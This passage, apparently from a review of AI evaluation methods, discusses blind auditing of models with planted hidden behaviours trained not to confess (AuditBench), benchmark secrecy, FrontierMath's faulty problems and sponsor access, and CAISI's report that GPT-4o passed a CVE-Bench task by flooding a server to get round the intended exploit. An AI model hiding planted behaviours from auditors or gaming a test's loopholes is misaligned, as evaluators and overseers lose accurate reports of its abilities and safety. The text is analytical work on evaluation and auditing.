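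Marks warns that researchers who know which faults a test contains may accidentally write instructions that steer the auditor towards them. An organizer therefore has to keep the faults secret from the auditor's developers as well as from the auditor.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using many different faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. An automated auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. This is enough to measure success rates on these models, although 14 behaviours are a small sample of what could go wrong.

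With only ordinary chat, the auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

The tools' benefits depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited models. On the easiest of the four types of model, the auditor found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs with the best tool. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and most made the auditor do worse. A benchmark with only the easiest type would have greatly overstated what the tools can do, much as the UK trial game did.

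*AuditBench* also shows that an auditor can be given the right clue and still miss the hidden behaviour. One planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from one tool described this explicitly, but the auditor took it for flattery. In other cases, tools distracted the auditor from questions that would have exposed the behaviour. A researcher who checked only whether a tool's output contained the right clue would have overestimated how much the tool helps.

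The auditor could make ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right, which raises the success rates. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the main results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

The people who built the tools weren't fully blind either, because they developed them on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the behaviours. The published results include these models. In one example that Sheshadri and colleagues highlight, a tool for reading internal activity raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but the model was one of those 12. A cleaner example is a behaviour not used in development, in which a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The auditor rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, but with a tool that gets the model to write users' messages,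 it found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Separate averages for the eight behaviours not used in development would show how well the tools generalize.

*AuditBench* is now public, so its models are known tasks for anyone who develops a new method. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a "blind auditor", a language model that doesn't know the planted behaviour. However, the auditor's instructions name PRISM-4, the fictional model that all the *AuditBench* models play. An auditor whose training data included the *AuditBench* paper could connect that name with the published list of 14 behaviours. The instructions also include the advice that models with a real hidden behaviour tend to mention it repeatedly. Such advice is a legitimate part of a method, but testing it fairly requires models that the people who wrote it haven't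 studied.

Automated auditors can repeat an auditing game many times, but a fully blind trial still needs new hidden behaviours. An organizer could freeze an auditor together with its instructions and tools, then have another group plant behaviours that the auditor's developers have never seen. Some of the models should have no planted behaviour, to reveal false alarms. After the trial, the organizer could release the models for use in developing auditors and commission new ones for the next round.

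## What secrecy costs and whom it disadvantages

An organizer who wants to repeat a blind audit has to plant new faults in new models, and other unannounced tests generally need new tasks too. Developers can still practise on a task after the organizer reveals it, but the organizer can't use it as an unannounced test for them again.

Good replacement tasks can be expensive. The research organization Epoch AI advertised payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* put the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million. Grading can take a lot of work too. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. They recruited 30 expert referees to grade the 39 solutions.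 They then published everything, so the next round needed new problems.

Some new tasks arise without anyone designing them. Sculley and colleagues describe the Konwinski Prize, which freezes entries for three months and then tests them on software issues reported in the meantime. Nobody has to keep these tasks secret, because they don't exist when the entries come in. But entrants know that they will be fixing software, so the prize provides new examples rather than new kinds of task. Somebody has to design new kinds of task, and AlgoPerf's organizers recommended dropping hidden workloads partly because they required similar work.

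### Robustness before reproducibility

Outsiders can't repeat a test exactly without its tasks. Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators of generative models should accept this loss, because published tasks can get into training data. They care more that a score is *robust*, meaning that leaked tasks haven't inflated it, than that others can reproduce it. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. A company may promise not to store the questions, but everyone there who handles them has to keep that promise without a mistake.

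This rule is stricter than necessary for the model under test, because the company fixed the model's weights before the questions arrived. But the company may train its next model on those questions. An evaluator can therefore trust the first result, but can't safely use the same questions to show that the next model behaves better, which is often what a safety report claims.

Sculley and colleagues recommend repeatable procedures instead of repeatable tests. Organizers would keep producing new tasks and run many systems on each batch at the same time. This makes it easy to compare systems within a batch but harder to compare results across batches. If the best score rises from 60% to 70% between two rounds, the systems may have improved or the tasks may have become easier. Running the previous winner, unchanged, on the new tasks would help distinguish these explanations, if its owner hasn't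 withdrawn it.

Some critics of this position point out that researchers publish new benchmarks almost daily, which should provide enough fresh tasks. Sculley and colleagues reply that a static benchmark stops being fresh once it is public, so everyone needs to take the test at the same time. Their argument is convincing if leakage is as common as they believe.

Their reply to the objection that deadlines shut out good late entries is weaker. They say that Kaggle contests have already extracted nearly all they can from the data, because combining entries has brought little or no improvement over the best ones. But this only shows that the entrants had exhausted the methods of the time. On the private ARC puzzles, for instance, later entrants more than doubled the best score of 2020.

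Others think existing leak-resistant benchmarks are good enough, especially LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where members of the public ask their own questions and vote on two models' answers. Sculley and colleagues doubt that an anonymous crowd can provide the expertise and carefully designed cases that a demanding test needs. Fresh questions also don't prevent selective reporting. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites evidence that companies tested up to 27 private variants of a model on LMArena and disclosed only the best result, which inflates the score.

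The last objection is that only real use shows how good a model is. Sculley and colleagues answer that controlled studies have driven the field's progress and help researchers understand why models succeed or fail. A simpler answer for safety is that users suffer the failures if real use is the test.

### Errors in tasks that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set.

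These errors made the scores hard to interpret. Of the 300 problems in the main part of the benchmark (Tiers 1–3), 128 were faulty. If the scoring program rejected correct answers to all of these, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 57%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on this part, which may have been close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised every model's score but left the ranking much the same. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better but understated how good the models were.

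Errors in a test can also hide differences between models. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of mistakes on the school mathematics test GSM8K, but Llama 405B made eight times as many as Claude on a cleaned-up version that Cruz and Aji describe.

Outsiders might have discovered from a small sample that many FrontierMath problems were faulty. If 42% of the problems in a large set are faulty, the chance that 12 chosen at random are all sound is about 1 in 700. Epoch AI has published 12 problems, but these would be a fair sample only if it picked them at random and checked them no more carefully than the rest.

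A faulty task can also let an agent pass without doing what the evaluator intended. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used language models to search the logs of past tests for such cases. In one test, CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a server's software, and the scoring program checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. CAISI reports that GPT-4o passed one task without exploiting the weakness, by sending the server endless random data until it stopped responding.

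CAISI found such false successes in at least 4.8% of the logs from its own non-public version of CVE-Bench, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for different kinds of cheating on two public benchmarks. This shows that a competent evaluator can overlook loopholes in a private test. It doesn't show that secrecy causes them, because the benchmarks test different things and CAISI's version also included public tasks. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, discovered that agents could look up later fixes in the software's history. They could then use the published logs to check how this had affected the leaderboard.

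Loopholes in evaluation tasks are unfair as well as misleading. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* points out that they effectively penalize models that follow the intent of their instructions. A trustworthy model can therefore look less capable than one that exploits the loopholes.

### Failing a method for a rule nobody stated

Suppose a company enters an office agent in a safety test, and one hidden task is to arrange a delivery. The agent finds a note about the customer's illness in the files and copies it into an optional comments box on the courier's online form. If the organizer announced beforehand that agents must not give customers' health information to outsiders without consent, the company has no reason to complain, because it knew the rule and the test measured whether its agent would apply that rule in an unfamiliar situation.

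But suppose the organizer fails the agent for booking the delivery after 6 p.m., because the imaginary office doesn't allow evening orders. Neither the company nor the agent could have known this rule, so the failure doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

There are also rules that people rarely state because they expect everyone to know them, such as not deleting the only copy of a customer's records. Failing an agent for breaking one is reasonable, since its users won't list them all either. The organizer should first check that the rule is obvious, for example by giving the task to several people who don't know what it tests.

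Running each hidden task twice, with and without the rule in the agent's instructions, would show why the agent breaks the rule. If it does so in 30% of runs without the instruction and 5% with it, most failures come from not knowing the rule or not thinking of it, and a user could prevent them by stating it. If the rate only falls to 28%, the agent can't or won't follow the rule even when told to, which is more serious.

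CAISI had to correct its rules for CVE-Bench. The old instructions didn't require agents to use the specified weakness, so GPT-4o broke no stated rule when it flooded the server. The instructions also limited agents to the information provided, although CAISI considered it legitimate to download the software's source code. The new instructions allow the download and warn that an agent will fail if it disables the server without using the specified weakness. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others.

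An organizer can tell the agent what is off limits without revealing which server or weakness it will face. But if the organizer warns against a specific shortcut, the test can't show whether the agent would have avoided that shortcut without the warning, so a general rule such as "solve the task only by the method described" is better.

### Who gains from surprise

Keeping tasks secret removes some of the advantage of being rich. A company that can afford to try 27 variants on a known test gains much less from them if it has to choose one before seeing the tasks. But a model trained on more text is still more likely to have encountered something like the hidden task, and a larger team can still prepare for more possibilities. In SIGMORPHON's surprise-language contest, one team had enough people to write grammars for 25 languages by hand.

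Computing power also helps during the test. First Proof set a limit of 24 hours but no limit on tokens. Abouzaid and colleagues found that academic teams could get better mathematics from existing models by building harnesses around them, but only at substantial expense. Cruz and Aji propose announcing limits on time, output length and tool use in advance. Such limits make comparisons between methods fairer, but they would be a mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, because a well-funded criminal wouldn't observe them.

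Organizers can accidentally favor an entrant through the way they choose tasks. First Proof's mathematicians tried their candidate problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. They couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems in the contest, because it wasn't available with a guarantee that nobody would retain the data. An entry built on one of the models they had tried would therefore have faced only problems that its base model had already failed. The mathematicians discarded only two candidates at this stage, so any handicap was probably small. It would be much larger if an organizer wrote hundreds of tasks and kept only those that one company's model failed.

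### Who holds the secret

A test is also unfair if one developer can see it and the others can't. When OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. A contractor then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about that support.

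Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI was finalizing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, but conceded that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

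Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics wanted the agreement in writing. They also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by scoring many small experimental models and keeping the changes that help. If OpenAI had done this, FrontierMath would have become a set of development tasks for OpenAI alone.

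OpenAI denied this. It said it downloaded FrontierMath long after finalizing the training data and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version, according to statements collected by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. If so, the score was fair despite the access, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems, which were not ready yet.

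TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that in April 2025, Epoch AI's own test gave o3 a lower score than OpenAI had announced. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different amounts of computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that access had inflated the first score.

Results for later models allow a more direct check. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro. Tier 4 is a smaller set of harder problems.

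| Model | Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, which is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would produce, though those 20 problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of more than 20 points. These results also come from the version with the errors. A better check would be to run another company's model on the same groups of problems. If its scores showed the same gaps, the problems' difficulty would explain them.

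Money from AI companies is less concerning if the organizer discloses it and keeps control of the test. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it announced them and ran all the systems itself. Its problem authors also had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that a private test gives its curator sole control over access, updates and scoring. *IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven business AI systems, several of them sold by competitors of Iterate.ai, which employs all of the paper's authors. They left out their own company's products and disclosed the conflict, but they concede that readers cannot refute results from private data.

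### What the remedies give away

Practice tasks in the same format as the unannounced ones prevent failures unrelated to ability, such as the formatting errors that may explain some of the zeros in the 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge. But they also let developers learn what the tasks look like and produce more of them, as developers did with ARC puzzles. If the organizer only wants to prevent formatting errors, very easy practice questions on unrelated subjects would be enough.

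Publishing the types of task gives away more. In the 2023 challenge, one team chose its training data to suit the two types mentioned in the rules. Cruz and Aji would keep even the types secret and publish only a syllabus with the formats, limits and scoring rules. This is a stricter test of generality, but it is fair only to systems whose developers claim they are general. It would be unfair, for example, to test a translation program on logic puzzles if its developer never claimed it could solve them.

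An independent custodian can hold both the tasks and the entries. Kaggle, for example, can run entrants' code on machines without network access, so the tasks can't leak out. But entrants have to hand over their models, which companies are reluctant to do with their best ones. Kaggle also belongs to Google, which competes with many of the companies that would have to trust it. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents, instead sends its private tasks to a company's servers, but only if the company guarantees that it won't keep the data or that it will restrict how the data is used. Companies don't have to hand over their models, but the organizers have to trust the guarantee.

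*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rely less on promises. The developer and the evaluator both send their material in encrypted form to a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt its memory so that even its operator can't read it. The chips also sign a fingerprint of the software they are running, which both sides check before sending anything. In a pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organization, without Google seeing the questions or MLCommons seeing the model's weights.

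Both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer won't conspire with the computer's operator, which in the pilot was Google's own cloud service. The evaluator also receives only overall scores. Without transcripts, CAISI could hardly have found the loopholes in CVE-Bench. An evaluator could run a program inside the enclave to look for loopholes, but the model's owner would have to approve the program.

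Publishing everything after scoring lets outsiders find errors and check the grading, but none of the tasks can then be reused as unannounced tests. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, publishes its method, results and some examples but withholds the live questions, so fewer tasks are lost. Another team could then build a similar test, but it couldn't check the original questions for errors. Cruz and Aji also suggest publishing a *hash* of the sealed tasks before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the tasks that would no longer match if anyone changed them. It doesn't reveal the tasks, but it can't show that they are sound or that nobody saw them early.

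Appeals against faulty tasks work only if entrants, or someone they trust, can see the tasks. Cruz and Aji propose that organizers disclose any scoring error, correct it and rerun every entry. Rerunning every entry is important because entrants mostly complain about errors that lowered their own scores, and entrants with more staff will find more such errors. The rerun must use the original frozen entries, since the appeal may have revealed the tasks. If an entry runs on a company's own servers, the organizer may be unable to verify that the model hasn't changed.
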